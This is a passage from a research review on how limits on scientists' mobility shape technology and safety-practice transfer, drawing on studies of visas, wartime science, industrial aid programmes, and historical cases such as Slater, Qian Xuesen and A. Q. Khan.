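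At the average firm, ten rejections led to about four hires abroad. The data don't track what happened to the rejected applicants, so it is unclear whether they were the people hired abroad. They might instead have joined a competitor in Bangalore or Shenzhen. The sample also covers only American multinationals, which leaves out both the Indian outsourcing companies that apply for the most H-1B visas and American start-ups with no foreign office.

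These results are the clearest evidence that a visa limit can move technical work to another country, even a rival. But the work stays inside the company that wanted to do it at home, so the company's rules for testing and release can still apply. Glennon counted jobs, so we can't tell from her figures whether they did.

### Contact cut off and restored

Most scientists stayed where they were during the First World War, but the war cut contact between those in the Allied countries (chiefly Britain, France and later the United States) and those in the Central Powers (chiefly Germany and Austria-Hungary). Foreign journals arrived late, and organisers cancelled international conferences or invited only one side. After the war Allied scientists boycotted their German and Austrian colleagues.

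Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, collected the papers in 160 leading journals from 1900 to 1930. After 1914 the share of citations that went to recent work from the enemy camp fell by about 85%, relative to work from home. Scientists kept citing the enemy's pre-war papers at close to the usual rate, so they probably hadn't seen the new ones, rather than refusing to cite them out of patriotism. The titles of papers in the two camps also grew less alike, which suggests that the two sides had begun to work on different things.

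Output then fell among scientists who had depended on research from the other side. American biochemists had relied on leading research from abroad, while American biologists had relied more on leading research from home. The study's estimates imply that after 1914 the biochemists published about 30% fewer papers a year than they would have if their output had followed the same trend as the biologists'. The losses were at least twice as large among scientists who had relied on the most-cited 1% of research as among those who had relied on the top 3% or 5%. The most productive scientists had the largest absolute drop in output.

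A world war disrupts science in many ways besides delaying journals, so the economists used more than 6,500 obituaries to check whether the scientists who had relied on foreign research died at unusual rates. They didn't. The results also held when the economists left out chemists, many of whom were developing poison gas, and when they compared only scientists in the same camp. These checks could not account for how conditions differ today, when a researcher in Beijing can download an American paper on the day it appears.

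Soviet mathematics is closer to a test of what happens when contact resumes. For most of the period from 1922, the Soviet government controlled its mathematicians' travel, letters and publications, and Soviet and American specialities drifted apart. In the late 1980s Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 in statistics. After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 mathematicians emigrated, about 30% of them to the United States, according to NBER's *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012). Flynn and three co-authors, whose study of more recent events follows, cite Ganguli's work as further evidence of the exodus.

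Borjas and Doran, in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, compared American mathematicians in fields where the Soviets were strong with those in fields where they were weak. Soviet émigrés brought ideas that Americans had never seen, but the Americans whose work overlapped most with theirs became less productive. They wrote fewer outstanding papers, and weaker mathematicians in those fields moved to less prestigious universities or stopped publishing. The émigrés' doctoral students did better than other students at the same universities, but this gain was smaller than the loss among students of Americans in the overlapping fields. The émigrés' own papers roughly made up for the drop in American output, so total output hardly grew.

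Borjas and Doran attribute this to competition for a limited number of university posts and journal pages. Mathematicians in countries that took in few émigrés also faced more competition, because Soviet mathematicians who had stayed at home could now send papers to the same journals. The explanation is plausible, but it raises a doubt about using paper counts as a measure. If journals print a roughly fixed number of papers, the count can't rise much, however good the new ideas are. Patent offices have no such limit, which may partly explain why the chemists' arrival looks so much more beneficial.

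Decades of isolation had made Soviet mathematics different from American mathematics, and stronger in some fields. A long separation could also drive apart two countries' methods of testing dangerous technology, making each side's safety results harder for the other to use when contact resumed. The evidence on mathematicians does not test this idea.

### Chinese scientists and students since 2016

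*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) is the most relevant study for current policy. It follows scientists and students from 2008 to 2019 and treats 2016 as the year relations between the United States and China began to sour. It mainly compares people with Chinese names to everyone else. For students, the economists used CVs that researchers posted on ORCID, a public website, and controlled for the country of each student's earlier degree.

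After 2016, ethnically Chinese students became 3.5 percentage points less likely to enter an American doctoral programme, a fall of about 15% relative to the average. Among those from the best universities, the fall was 5.7 points. Most of the students who turned away seem to have gone to other English-speaking countries, where enrolment rose by 2.2 points. The economists found no increase in enrolment at Chinese universities. The shift to other English-speaking countries fits Zwetsloot's argument that allies compete for the same people.

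Graduates of American universities followed a different pattern. After 2016, ethnically Chinese graduates became 3.6 percentage points less likely to take their first job in the United States, but the share who took one in another English-speaking country rose by less than one point. About three-quarters of the shift must have been to countries where English is not the main language. Flynn and colleagues don't say which, but China is the obvious candidate. If so, the tension diverted people who hadn't yet trained in America to third countries and sent home some of those who had, a smaller group but one that knows more. Neither group is a random sample, because scientists choose whether to post their CVs, and those who do publish more than those who don't.

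Researchers already in the United States were affected too. After 2016, those with Chinese names published about 8% fewer papers than similar colleagues and stopped publishing at a 10% higher rate. The economists estimate that 1,858 more researchers stopped publishing as a result. Some may have kept working at companies or abroad, which a count of papers wouldn't show.

Researchers in China, meanwhile, cited American work less. The American share of their references fell by 6.5% of its earlier level, relative to the British share, and the fall was steepest for recent work of the highest quality. But their output barely changed. The economists matched scientists in China who had relied heavily on American research with others who had relied on British research. The first group published about 2% fewer papers after 2016, which is too small a difference to distinguish from chance.

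This is far from the 30% loss among American biochemists after 1914. The interruption was milder, with citations falling by 6.5% rather than 85%, and the data end only three years after it began. Chinese science was also growing fast, so a researcher who ignored an American paper could often find a Chinese one. The result gives some support to the hypothesis that gaining or losing contact changes little, at least for the technical output of a large country with strong laboratories of its own. It does not show whether Chinese laboratories missed out on safety practice over the same years, because a laboratory can keep publishing at the same rate while its testing methods fall behind.

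It's also doubtful that mobility restrictions caused much of this. The China Initiative and new limits on student visas began in 2018, two years after the first declines. Students with Chinese names who had never studied in China turned away from the United States too, and researchers with Chinese surnames but Western first names, many of them probably American-born, also published less. Chinese enrolment fell most in Republican-leaning states. Flynn and colleagues conclude that people were reacting mainly to perceived hostility, including hostility towards people no rule had targeted. Their data stop before Proclamation 10043, so they can't show the added effect of an outright visa ban.

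Aghion and colleagues (2023) and Jia and colleagues (2024) have also examined how the China Initiative affected collaboration and publication. Because the declines had started by 2016, anyone comparing scientists' output before and after 2018 has to separate the effect of the prosecutions from the existing decline. Anyone studying the visa rules of 2025 and 2026 will have the same difficulty.

### Where the technical work went

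Statistical studies only partly support the common warning from defenders of open borders for scientists that a country which shuts out talent will hand its technology to a rival. Hitler's Germany drove many chemists to the United States, and the H-1B visa cap moved research jobs to China. But after the American immigration quotas, much of the lost work seems not to have been done anywhere. American-born scientists had fewer people to learn from and invented less, while Canada's inventors carried on much as before. When the First World War cut scientists off from colleagues in the opposing camp, research suffered on both sides.

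Whether a country gains from displaced scientists seems to depend on whether it has room for them. American chemistry could absorb the émigrés, who drew new people into their fields. In American mathematics there were few spare posts, and the newcomers gained largely at other mathematicians' expense. A country that is expanding its AI laboratories and hiring quickly is more like American chemistry, so results from mathematics probably understate what it would gain from returnees. The chemists' example also suggests that the gain would come largely through the people the returnees teach, and could take more than a decade to appear in full.

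Economists could apply the same methods to safety practice. The easiest way would be to repeat the citation comparison between American and British research using only papers on safety. If Chinese scientists' citations to American safety papers fell further than their citations to other American papers, that would be evidence that tension had harmed safety knowledge more than other knowledge, at least in written form. To study habits of caution, economists would need something more like accident reports or inspection records from before and after displaced scientists arrived. With such records from the American laboratories that hired the 26 chemists, they could test whether the newcomers' fields became safer as well as more inventive, and whether the students they trained worked more carefully than other people's students.

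## Industrial transfer programmes that separated machines from working practice

The studies of displaced scientists counted papers, patents and jobs, which don't distinguish between the different things a newcomer brings. Industrial aid programmes sometimes separate machines from working practice by giving some factories only foreign machines and others both machines and training from foreign experts. Economists then compare how the factories perform over the following decades. The training often covers how to check work, maintain equipment and report problems, so it is a closer proxy for safety practice than patents are. But none of the programmes below was designed to transfer safety practice, and the best-known study of one has just lost credibility.

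### The retracted Italian study

Giorcelli (2019), in *The Long-Term Effects of Management and Technology Transfers*, studied a 1950s American aid programme that trained Italian managers in the United States and supplied Italian firms with advanced American machines. An unexpected budget cut had supposedly confined the programme to five provinces, so Giorcelli could compare firms there with firms elsewhere that had applied but missed out. She reported that firms whose managers had trained in America did better for at least fifteen years, while the gains from machines alone levelled off. According to Ansell (2026), in *Performing the Social Sciences*, the reported effects on firms' survival, sales, employment and productivity were all strong.

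The *American Economic Review* retracted the paper on 1 December 2026 and published a comment by the economic historian Davide Cantoni under the same title, *The Long-Term Effects of Management and Technology Transfers* (2026). Cantoni found no sign that the programme was limited to certain provinces, and he could not locate the archival records on the participating firms. According to Il Post's *C'è un grosso caso di frode nel mondo accademico* (2026), he put the number of travellers at about 360, not 1,275. One of the five supposed provinces, Monza, did not become a province until 2004.

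Giorcelli sent images of documents to the journal to support her account. A font specialist hired by the journal concluded that nine of the ten contained text from the digital era, according to the Daily Bruin's *Economics journal retracts UCLA professor’s article, citing evidence authenticity issues* (2026). Giorcelli contests the retraction. The programme did exist, but the study's estimates can no longer serve as evidence that the effects of training outlast those of machines.

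### Soviet machines and Soviet training in China

A similar comparison comes from China. In the 1950s the Soviet Union helped the new Communist government build huge industrial complexes, mostly in heavy industry, that copied Soviet factories. Planners called them the 156 Projects, although the final number was 139. *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development* (Giorcelli and Li, 2026) followed the 304 steel plants among them until 2000.

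The Soviet side promised each plant modern machines, and then a team of experts for about three years. The experts taught engineers mathematics, physics, chemistry and planning. They taught supervisors quality control and how to manage workers, and showed technicians how to run the new equipment. Almost everything arrived late. Fires, floods and railway accidents destroyed equipment meant for China. The furnaces were so new that Soviet experts had to learn to operate them first, and their interpreters took longer than planned to learn Chinese. In the meantime the plants ran on old Chinese equipment.

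In July 1960, as the alliance broke down, Moscow suddenly stopped sending machines and withdrew its experts, who took their technical papers with them. By then 98 of the steel plants had received both machines and training, 91 had received only machines, and 115 had received neither. The withdrawal was a plain case of a state restricting the movement of its specialists. Western countries had an embargo on China until at least 1978, so the plants had few other foreigners to ask.

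Three of the plants, at Baotou, Tangshan and Taiyuan, were supposed to copy the same furnace plant in Volgograd. Baotou received both the furnace and the training. Tangshan received the furnace, but the experts had to go home before they reached it. A fire destroyed the furnace meant for Taiyuan, and it was never replaced. Giorcelli and Li quote a visitor in the early 1960s who found systematic quality control and high-quality steel at Baotou. At Tangshan he saw workers "copying Soviet designs and products without thinking" and an enormous amount of scrap. The Tangshan workers were in much the same position as Collins's laser builders who had a circuit diagram but had never visited a working laboratory.

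Giorcelli and Li found the same pattern across all 304 plants.

| Years after the transfer | Output of plants with machines only, compared with plants that got neither | Output of plants with machines and training, compared with machines only |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | No clear difference | +7.9% |
| 20 | Gain fading out | +19.1% |
| 40 | No clear difference | +48.7% |

The advantage from machines alone peaked at 12% after seven years. Productivity (output for a given amount of labour, equipment and materials) followed a similar course. This is partly because machines wear out and become obsolete. In the 1960s and 1970s, only the trained plants developed new steelmaking processes and replaced their Soviet equipment with modern machinery. After China opened to trade in 1978, the trained plants exported more high-quality steel and relied less on Western equipment.

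Suppliers and customers of the trained plants also became more productive and upgraded their technology, but firms linked to plants that had received only machines did not. But Heblich and colleagues (2022), whose work Giorcelli and Li cite, compared counties that hosted the projects with similar counties that didn't. They found that the projects eventually held back production nearby, because the host counties had become too specialised.

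The Chinese figures are best treated as provisional until someone else has examined the plant reports. They come mainly from these reports, which are restricted and which outsiders can't easily check. One of the two authors also wrote the retracted Italian paper, and Il Post reports that other economists have since begun to question more of her studies. The retraction concerns only the Italian paper, on which Li did not work, and doesn't prove that the Chinese study has a problem. But both papers found that the benefits of machines fade while those of training last, and the Italian paper can't be used to support the Chinese result.

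The study has ordinary weaknesses too. Chinese managers had reason to exaggerate output because the state rewarded them for meeting targets. Giorcelli and Li reply that the reports were for internal use, that others in the industry checked them, and that customers would have noticed missing steel. The delays were also not randomly assigned. The three groups of plants had similar output, workforces and locations beforehand, but officials could still have favoured some in ways the records don't show.

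Two gaps in the design matter more for safety practice. No plant received training without machines, so the study can't show what experts achieve on their own. Hardly any plant received only about half of the training. The nine plants still being trained when the experts left had already had 32 to 35 of the planned 36 months, so we can't tell whether one year would have been enough.

One habit the Soviet experts taught looks like safety practice. At the end of each shift, workers inspected the machines thoroughly and handed them to the next shift in good condition. Such an inspection can catch a fault before it injures someone, but the experts introduced it so that production could start at once. Giorcelli and Li did not track whether the habit survived.

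### A randomised trial in Indian textile plants

The most reliable evidence that outsiders can change how a factory works comes from a randomised trial near Mumbai. In *Does Management Matter?*, Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2013) recruited 17 family-owned firms that wove cotton cloth, most of them large by Indian standards. The economists listed 38 practices that are routine in good factories elsewhere, such as recording every defect, servicing machines before they break, and keeping track of stored yarn. The plants followed only a minority of these practices.

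Consultants from an international firm spent a month in each of 20 plants, working out what was wrong. In 14 of the plants, chosen at random, they stayed for four more months to help managers put the practices in place. The other six got only the diagnosis. The trial therefore compared telling plants what to do with helping them do it. Adoption of the practices rose by about 38 percentage points in the plants that got help and by about 12 points in the others.

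Productivity rose by 17% in the first year in the plants that got help. Fewer rolls of cloth needed repair, and the plants had less money tied up in stored yarn. The economists estimated that each plant's annual profit rose by roughly $300,000, which was more than the consulting would have cost at commercial rates. The owners hadn't adopted the practices earlier mostly because they lacked information. Some had never heard of a particular practice, while others believed that their quality was already good enough and that the practice wouldn't pay. This is close to the problem of absorptive capacity, since a firm that has never measured its defects has trouble seeing the value of measuring them.

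Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues revisited the plants about nine years after the trial began (*Do Management Interventions Last?*, 2020). The plants had dropped roughly half of the practices they had adopted but were still well ahead of the comparison plants, so the months of help had a lasting effect. When asked why practices had lapsed, people often said that the plant manager had left or that the directors no longer had time to supervise.

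The practices had spread widely within the firms, from the plants in the trial to others with the same owners. Few had demonstrably spread between firms, even though the firms were in the same business and region.

The trial's sample of twenty plants is very small. The owners had agreed to let consultants in, which many would refuse to do, and they paid nothing for it. Results from family firms weaving cloth may not apply to a research laboratory, where staff are better educated and already used to measuring things. But because plants were assigned at random, the trial avoids the main worry about the Chinese steel plants, that someone chose the ones most likely to succeed.

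Some of the changes probably made the plants safer. Photographs in the 2013 paper show flammable rubbish in a corridor and uncovered chemicals, and the consultants' work included clearing the factory floor. But the economists measured defects, stocks and output, not injuries or fires.

### Norms that individuals carry

In both programmes, teams of experts taught whole organisations. A returnee usually arrives alone, so it also matters whether individuals carry norms from one country to another.

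In *Democracy and Foreign Education*, Spilimbergo (2009) assembled figures since the 1950s on how many students each country sent abroad and where they went, and compared them with measures of democracy at home. Countries tended to become more democratic when more of their students had trained abroad, but only if the students had gone to democracies. If foreign education mattered only because it made people richer or better informed, a degree from Moscow should have helped promote democracy too.

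The result is a correlation between countries, and the cause may run the other way. A government that is already relaxing its control may let more students leave for democracies, so the political change would explain the student numbers. Spilimbergo controlled for lasting differences between countries, but that doesn't remove this problem. His data also don't follow individuals, so they can't show what returning students did. Bashar al-Assad trained as an eye doctor in London before he ruled Syria, and China has sent vast numbers of students to democracies and remains a one-party state. Single cases can't refute an average, but these suggest that people who come home with new norms need some opportunity to act on them.

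*Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement* (Fisman and Miguel, 2007) has better data on individual behaviour. Diplomatic immunity let United Nations diplomats in New York ignore parking fines, and between 1997 and 2002 they left more than 150,000 tickets unpaid. They all faced the same lack of enforcement, so differences between them should reflect something they brought from home. Diplomats from countries that surveys rate as corrupt ran up many more unpaid tickets than those from countries such as Norway and Sweden, who had almost none.

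In October 2002 the city began taking away the diplomatic plates of cars with more than three unpaid tickets, and unpaid violations fell by about 98%. The diplomats had the same upbringing and the same governments as before, but they could now lose their plates. Norms from home, which had made a large difference while nobody enforced the rules, made very little difference once the city did.

It is hard to generalise from diplomats to researchers. Governments choose their own diplomats, employ them throughout their postings and call them home after a few years, so a diplomat in New York still works for the organisation whose habits he shows, while a researcher who joins a company in Hangzhou has left her old organisation. A diplomat can also decide alone where to park, but a researcher needs her managers' support to postpone a launch.

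### From management practice to safety practice

Most of what the Soviet experts taught in China was how to make more and better steel, which is capability know-how. The machines and training in the Chinese study therefore don't correspond to capability and safety. If the Chinese result holds up, it shows that capability know-how is hard to transfer by shipping machines alone and lasts a long time once people have learned it. It gives no reason to think that safety practice would last better or worse.

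The Indian trial is a closer comparison, since routines such as recording defects have the same form as routines for recording near misses. But the weaving practices paid for themselves within about a year, yet the owners had not adopted them without help and later dropped half of them. A safety test that delays a product costs the company money immediately, and if the test works, the benefit is an accident that never happens. If owners drop profitable practices because the directors are busy, they seem unlikely to keep up unprofitable safety practices out of conviction.

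Safety methods that also improve the product, such as training on human feedback, should spread about as well as the Indian practices did. Tests for dangerous abilities that customers never ask about lack that advantage. As with the parking tickets, their spread may depend less on what the newcomer believes than on whether anyone at the destination can impose a penalty.

Both programmes also relied on people who wanted the transfer to happen. Moscow sent its experts at Beijing's request, and the Indian owners let the consultants in. The evidence suggests that working practice can cross borders when people teach it on site for months or years and the owners want it. Restricting mobility tends to remove the teachers and does not make the owners want safety practice more.

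A returnee could partly fill the gap. She doesn't have a consultant's mandate to change how the company is run, but she may stay for ten years, whereas the consultants in India left after five months. However, if she is the only person there who knows why a test matters, the company may stop running it when she changes jobs, as the Indian plants dropped practices when a manager left.

The Indian practices spread easily between plants with the same owner but hardly at all between competitors. If the same holds for AI companies, a researcher's testing routines are more likely to survive a move to her employer's foreign office than a move to a rival.

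## Case histories of people who carried dangerous or protected technology abroad

Unlike the Soviet engineers in China and the consultants in India, the people in the best-known stories of technology transfer usually had no permission to teach. Some broke the law to leave, and governments drove others out. Historians have studied a few of them closely enough to look for habits of caution as well as technical skill.

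### Samuel Slater and Britain's ban on emigrating artisans

In 1718 Parliament made it a crime to entice skilled workers abroad. By the late 1780s it had also banned the export of textile machinery and of equipment for making metal goods, glass, paper and pottery. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) uses the Board of Trade's records to show that the policy grew more contradictory and harder to enforce. Emigrants could lie about their trade. Samuel Mearbeck, an emigrant, told his mother in 1817 that customs officers in Boston had asked how he got his cutlery tools out of England without swearing a false oath. He replied by quoting a satirical poem that blames whoever imposes the oath.

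Samuel Slater left England in 1789, aged 21. He had risen from apprentice to overseer in a mill that used Richard Arkwright's water-powered spinning machines, and American bounties for such knowledge attracted him, according to the National Park Service's *Lowell, Story of an Industrial City*. He memorised the machines and sailed as a farm labourer. American Heritage's *Technology Transfer* adds that he told his mother only in a letter posted a few hours before boarding. In Rhode Island, a merchant named Moses Brown already owned spinning machines but, much like the workers at Tangshan with their Soviet furnace, couldn't make them work. Slater had a mill running by December 1790. Twenty years later the country had 61 cotton mills, and people who had trained under Slater did much to spread them. Jeremy found in *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States* that entrepreneurs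 further south, in Philadelphia, took up only some parts of the new British technology, and that markets and technical constraints influenced which ones.

Slater also brought English working habits. His first nine workers were children aged 7 to 12, and the National Park Service's *Samuel Slater* traces his practice of employing whole families to the mills he had left. He evidently remembered how to run a factory as well as how to build the machines, and he brought over practices that a more careful person would have left behind.

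Massachusetts passed the first American factory safety law in 1877, according to the U.S. Department of Labor. That was 87 years after Slater's mill opened, but the gap greatly overstates how slowly safety practice spread, because Slater couldn't have brought rules that Britain didn't yet have. Parliament passed its first factory act in 1802, with no means of enforcing it, and created factory inspectors in 1833. Massachusetts appointed its own in 1879. Factory inspection therefore took 46 years to reach the United States, compared with about 20 for Arkwright's system. Britain's ban on artisans emigrating can't explain the difference, since Parliament repealed it in 1824, nine years before Britain had any factory inspectors who might have emigrated.

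Massachusetts did not need an immigrant to explain the British rules either. Its legislators borrowed heavily from the British acts, other states copied parts of the Massachusetts law word for word, and Pennsylvania sent an official to study it. The delay was mostly political. States passed factory laws largely under pressure from organised labour, and opponents in Connecticut delayed one until 1887, partly by warning that inspectors might reveal trade secrets. Ten years later Connecticut still had only one inspector. *State Investigations*, also from the U.S. Department of Labor, gives a more favourable account of Massachusetts, where workers in three towns had no complaints about machine guarding in 1882.

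Slater kept up with English developments by letter, so he knew about the Belper West Mill, which William Strutt began in 1793 with an iron frame that would not burn. But Sande reports in *The Textile Factory in Pre-Civil War Rhode Island* that American owners generally thought this kind of building too expensive, and they had plenty of timber. In the 1820s some of them adopted a cheaper method, with heavy beams and thick plank floors that burn slowly. English builders seem to have used it by 1816.

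Zachariah Allen, a Rhode Island mill owner, was one of the pioneers of slow-burning construction and also installed a fire pump and a fire wall. Because his insurer refused to lower his premium, he and other owners founded a mutual insurance company in 1835, as *Zachariah Allen (1795-1882)* recounts. The company accepted only well-protected mills, charged them less and inspected them. Slow-burning construction then became standard across New England. Slater had known about fire-resistant mills since the 1790s, but the practice spread only when it became cheap and insurers charged less for mills that used it.

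### Refugees from Germany

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist working in Berlin, left Germany in the spring of 1933, just before the Nazi government began dismissing Jewish academics. In London that autumn he worked out how a nuclear chain reaction might release energy on a large scale, and he later assigned a patent on the idea to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. By 1939 he was in New York, where he helped write Albert Einstein's letter warning President Roosevelt about atomic bombs.

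Two other refugees, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, calculated in Birmingham in early 1940 that an atomic bomb would need far less uranium-235 than physicists had assumed. They had time to work on this partly because security rules meant to protect secret radar research kept them out of it.

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, twelve years after the dismissals. By then the project employed more than 100,000 people, most of them Americans, so the refugees' main contribution was to get it started early.

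Some of the refugee physicists who worked on the atomic bomb also tried to limit its development and use. In 1939 Leo Szilard asked physicists in several countries to stop publishing results on chain reactions, but a group in Paris published anyway. In June 1945 James Franck, who had resigned his chair at Göttingen in protest at the Nazi dismissals of Jewish academics, led a committee of seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory. The Franck Report opposed a surprise attack on Japan, warning that it would make an arms race more likely, and proposed first demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place. A panel of four senior scientists told the government that they saw no acceptable alternative to military use, and the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August.

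In 1957 Szilard and another member of Franck's committee, Eugene Rabinowitch, met 20 other scientists from both sides of the Cold War in the Canadian village of Pugwash. The meeting followed a manifesto against nuclear war by Bertrand Russell and Einstein. The meetings became a regular series, and at later ones American and Soviet scientists discussed coded locks for nuclear weapons.

The rest of the group doesn't support the conclusion that exile made these scientists cautious. Four of the seven members of Franck's committee were Americans. Enrico Fermi, one of the senior scientists who advised the government, was a refugee from Fascist Italy. Edward Teller, who also left Germany in 1933, became the best-known advocate of the hydrogen bomb. Klaus Fuchs, the Soviet spy at Los Alamos, had fled Germany the same year.

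The Franck Report and Pugwash also fit the definition of safety practice only loosely. They concerned whether and how governments should use the weapon, and the scientists involved had no power to stop anything. The famous documents don't help answer the separate question of whether the refugees made the wartime laboratories safer.

Other refugees went to Turkey, and they clearly did take organisational practice with them. In 1933 the Turkish government closed the old university in Istanbul, dismissed more than half of its teachers and opened Istanbul University in its place. Philipp Schwartz, a pathologist who had lost his post in Frankfurt, was running an office in Zurich that found jobs for dismissed colleagues. In July he travelled to Ankara, where he and the education minister agreed on about thirty appointments in a single day.

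The newcomers took charge of institutes and hospital clinics. Their contracts required them to learn Turkish and to write textbooks for their students. They set up seminars and specialised libraries on the German model and trained the Turkish assistants who later replaced them. One of them, the jurist Ernst Hirsch, helped draft a 1946 law that gave Turkish universities considerable autonomy.

The refugees were able to transfer their working practices to Istanbul mainly because the government wanted a new kind of university and gave them the authority to build it. They also arrived as a group, so a surgeon who wanted to change how his clinic worked had a pathologist nearby with the same training. But the knowledge wasn't dangerous or protected, nobody seems to have measured its effect on safety, and much of the story comes from the refugees' own memoirs. Some of the most eminent refugees soon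 left, including the mathematician Richard von Mises, who moved to the United States in 1939.

### Qian Xuesen and China's missiles

Qian Xuesen is the standard example of a restriction that backfired. He came to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1935, took his doctorate at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory there and advised the US Army Air Forces. In 1950 officials who suspected him of communism withdrew his security clearance, then stopped him when he tried to leave for China. Krige (2018) writes that they kept him under constant surveillance until 1955, then let him sail in exchange for American prisoners from the Korean War. Dan Kimball, under-secretary of the Navy when the affair began, reportedly called it the stupidest thing the country ever did.

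The popular claim that the United States gave China its missile programme by deporting Qian Xuesen is doubtful. Erickson (2014), in *China's space development history*, notes that Mao approved a nuclear weapons programme in January 1955, nearly nine months before Qian arrived, so China would have needed a way to deliver the weapons whether or not he came. Qian did press for missiles over aircraft, and within a year of his return he was running a new missile academy. But the case for missiles was strong without him, since China's bombers could not reach Moscow or Washington.

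China's first missiles came from the Soviet Union, which agreed in September 1956 to send two R-1s, copies of the German V-2 rocket, along with five professors, and to train 50 Chinese students. The Chinese found the R-1 crude and asked for more. In 1957 and 1958 they received 11 of the larger R-2s and about 100 experts, and FAS's *DF-1* lists production licences and technical documents as part of the deal. To get what the agreements left out, Chinese students in Moscow copied restricted notes and quizzed their professors about more advanced missiles, according to a report by the U.S. House of Representatives.

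Chinese leaders expected the alliance to break down and ordered technicians at the main test base to learn everything they could before the Soviet experts left. The last advisers had gone by 24 August 1960. Seventeen days later China launched a Soviet R-2 with Chinese propellant, and on 5 November it launched its own copy, the DF-1.

Domestic training supplied most of the workforce. The missile academy received several thousand engineers and military staff and several thousand demobilised soldiers in 1958 and 1959, then several thousand graduates in 1960. By 1961 China's missile factories employed more than 15,000 people. Few of these recruits knew much about rockets, and Day reports in *A dragon in winter* that Qian had to begin by teaching students basic aeronautical engineering. He had help from about a hundred other returnees from the West, including specialists in materials, aerodynamics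 and automatic control.

Historians disagree about how much Qian contributed. Erickson credits him with a critical role in winning money and priority from Mao and Premier Zhou Enlai, and with promoting the Program Evaluation and Review Technique, an American method, which the Soviet Union lacked, for scheduling large projects. Lewis (2009) is more sceptical in the obituary *Qian Xuesen (1911-2009)*. He points out that Qian was not the principal designer of any Chinese rocket or satellite, that dozens of other scientists made invaluable contributions, and that Qian's enthusiasm may sometimes have set the programme back.

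Lewis drew partly on *A Place for One's Mat* (Kulacki and Lewis, 2009), which is based on Chinese histories that political authorities had vetted. Such histories are incomplete, but they are unlikely to understate Qian's importance, because the Chinese government has long promoted him as a national hero. *The Celebrification of Qian Xuesen* (Geppert, 2025) examines how that public image developed. The title "father of Chinese spaceflight" became common only in the 1990s, and Qian objected to such titles.

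On this evidence, the Soviet Union supplied the hardware and much of the early instruction, China trained most of the workforce, and Qian and the other returnees helped turn beginners into an organisation that could design its own missiles. If Qian had stayed in California, China would probably still have copied the R-2 at about the same time. The DF-2, China's first successful missile of its own design, flew in June 1964. It might well have come later without him, though nobody can say by how much.

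It's harder to tell whether Qian brought caution with him. He may not have learned much at Caltech, where he belonged to a group of rocket experimenters that other students nicknamed the Suicide Squad. The programme seems to have become more careful mainly because of its own failures. The first DF-2 crashed in March 1962 because vibrations had weakened its engine structure. Qian directed the investigation, and afterwards the engineers paid more attention to testing, quality control and protection from contamination. All eight test flights in 1964 and 1965 succeeded.

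Those measures made the missiles work, so they were as much technical know-how as safety practice. A trial in October 1966 provides better evidence about safety practice. Officials decided to use a live nuclear warhead because they thought realism required it. The missile flew 800 kilometres, passing over an area where about 10,000 people lived. It carried a self-destruct mechanism and a lock to prevent an accidental explosion, and the warhead went off above its target as planned. The programme's engineers could build safety devices, but its leaders still accepted a risk that a more cautious government would have refused.

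### A. Q. Khan and the stolen centrifuges

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took uranium enrichment secrets out of the Netherlands. From 1972 he worked in Amsterdam for a subcontractor of URENCO, a British, Dutch and West German company that enriches uranium in centrifuges, cylinders that spin fast enough to separate its lighter and heavier atoms. The centrifuge designs were secret, but in 1974 his employer had him help translate some of the most advanced ones from German.

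Dutch officials grew suspicious of A. Q. Khan, and in October 1975 his employer moved him to other work. Two months later he went to Pakistan on what colleagues thought was a holiday, and he stayed there. He took centrifuge designs and the names of companies that made the parts. Moving him to other work may have limited what he learned, but it came too late to protect the designs and may have prompted him to leave.

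Pakistan enriched its first uranium in 1978 and could probably make weapons-grade material by the early 1980s. Khan later took most of the credit, just as Qian's admirers gave most of it to Qian. But European firms sold Pakistan essential parts, a rival Pakistani agency designed bombs of its own, and China reportedly supplied a tested bomb design. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998.

Libya later bought much of the same technology from Khan's smuggling network, which sold it centrifuges, components and drawings of a bomb from the late 1990s. When Libya gave up its nuclear weapons effort in December 2003, it had run only a few small groups of centrifuges and had enriched no uranium. Political hesitation and missing parts may explain some of the difference from Pakistan, but Libya also lacked a large team of engineers like Pakistan's, who had spent years learning to make the centrifuges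 work.

URENCO's plants worked under international inspection, and its three governments had agreed not to help other countries build nuclear weapons. Neither obligation applied to Khan's work in Pakistan. To enrich uranium, his laboratory must have learned to handle uranium hexafluoride, the corrosive gas that centrifuges spin, but there is little public evidence on how carefully it did so or whether its rules came from the Netherlands. Pakistan set up a formal authority to control its nuclear weapons only in 2000, more than twenty years after it first enriched uranium. The military ran the new system and removed Khan from his laboratory the following year. By then he had sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya.

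### Soviet weapon scientists who mostly stayed

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, Western governments feared that unpaid weapons scientists would sell their skills abroad. Russia tried to stop them at the border. In late 1992, for example, authorities at a Moscow airport held back about sixty missile specialists bound for North Korea.

Western governments chose to pay scientists to stay. In November 1992 the United States, the European Community, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center, which opened in Moscow in 1994. It paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research, usually with foreign collaborators, and supported tens of thousands of people over the next two decades. Russia withdrew in 2015 and the centre moved to Kazakhstan.

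The feared exodus never came, but it's hard to say how much the grants contributed to that. Many scientists had families, pensions and reputations at home, and some may have gone abroad unnoticed. The best direct evidence is a survey of 602 Russian scientists that Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber published in 2005. About a fifth said they would consider working in Iran, Iraq, North Korea or Syria, and those with Western grants were less likely to say so. But grant winners may have differed from the rest to begin with, and scientists who would consider such a job may not take one.

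It is also unclear how much the scientists could have passed on. For *Barriers to bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley interviewed former members of the American and Soviet biological weapons programmes. She found that such weapons were slow and expensive to develop and rarely worked as well as their makers hoped, regardless of funding. Lack of knowledge was a bigger obstacle than lack of materials. According to George Mason University (2024), where she teaches, she also argues that experience with civilian uses of biological agents does not easily carry over to making weapons from them.

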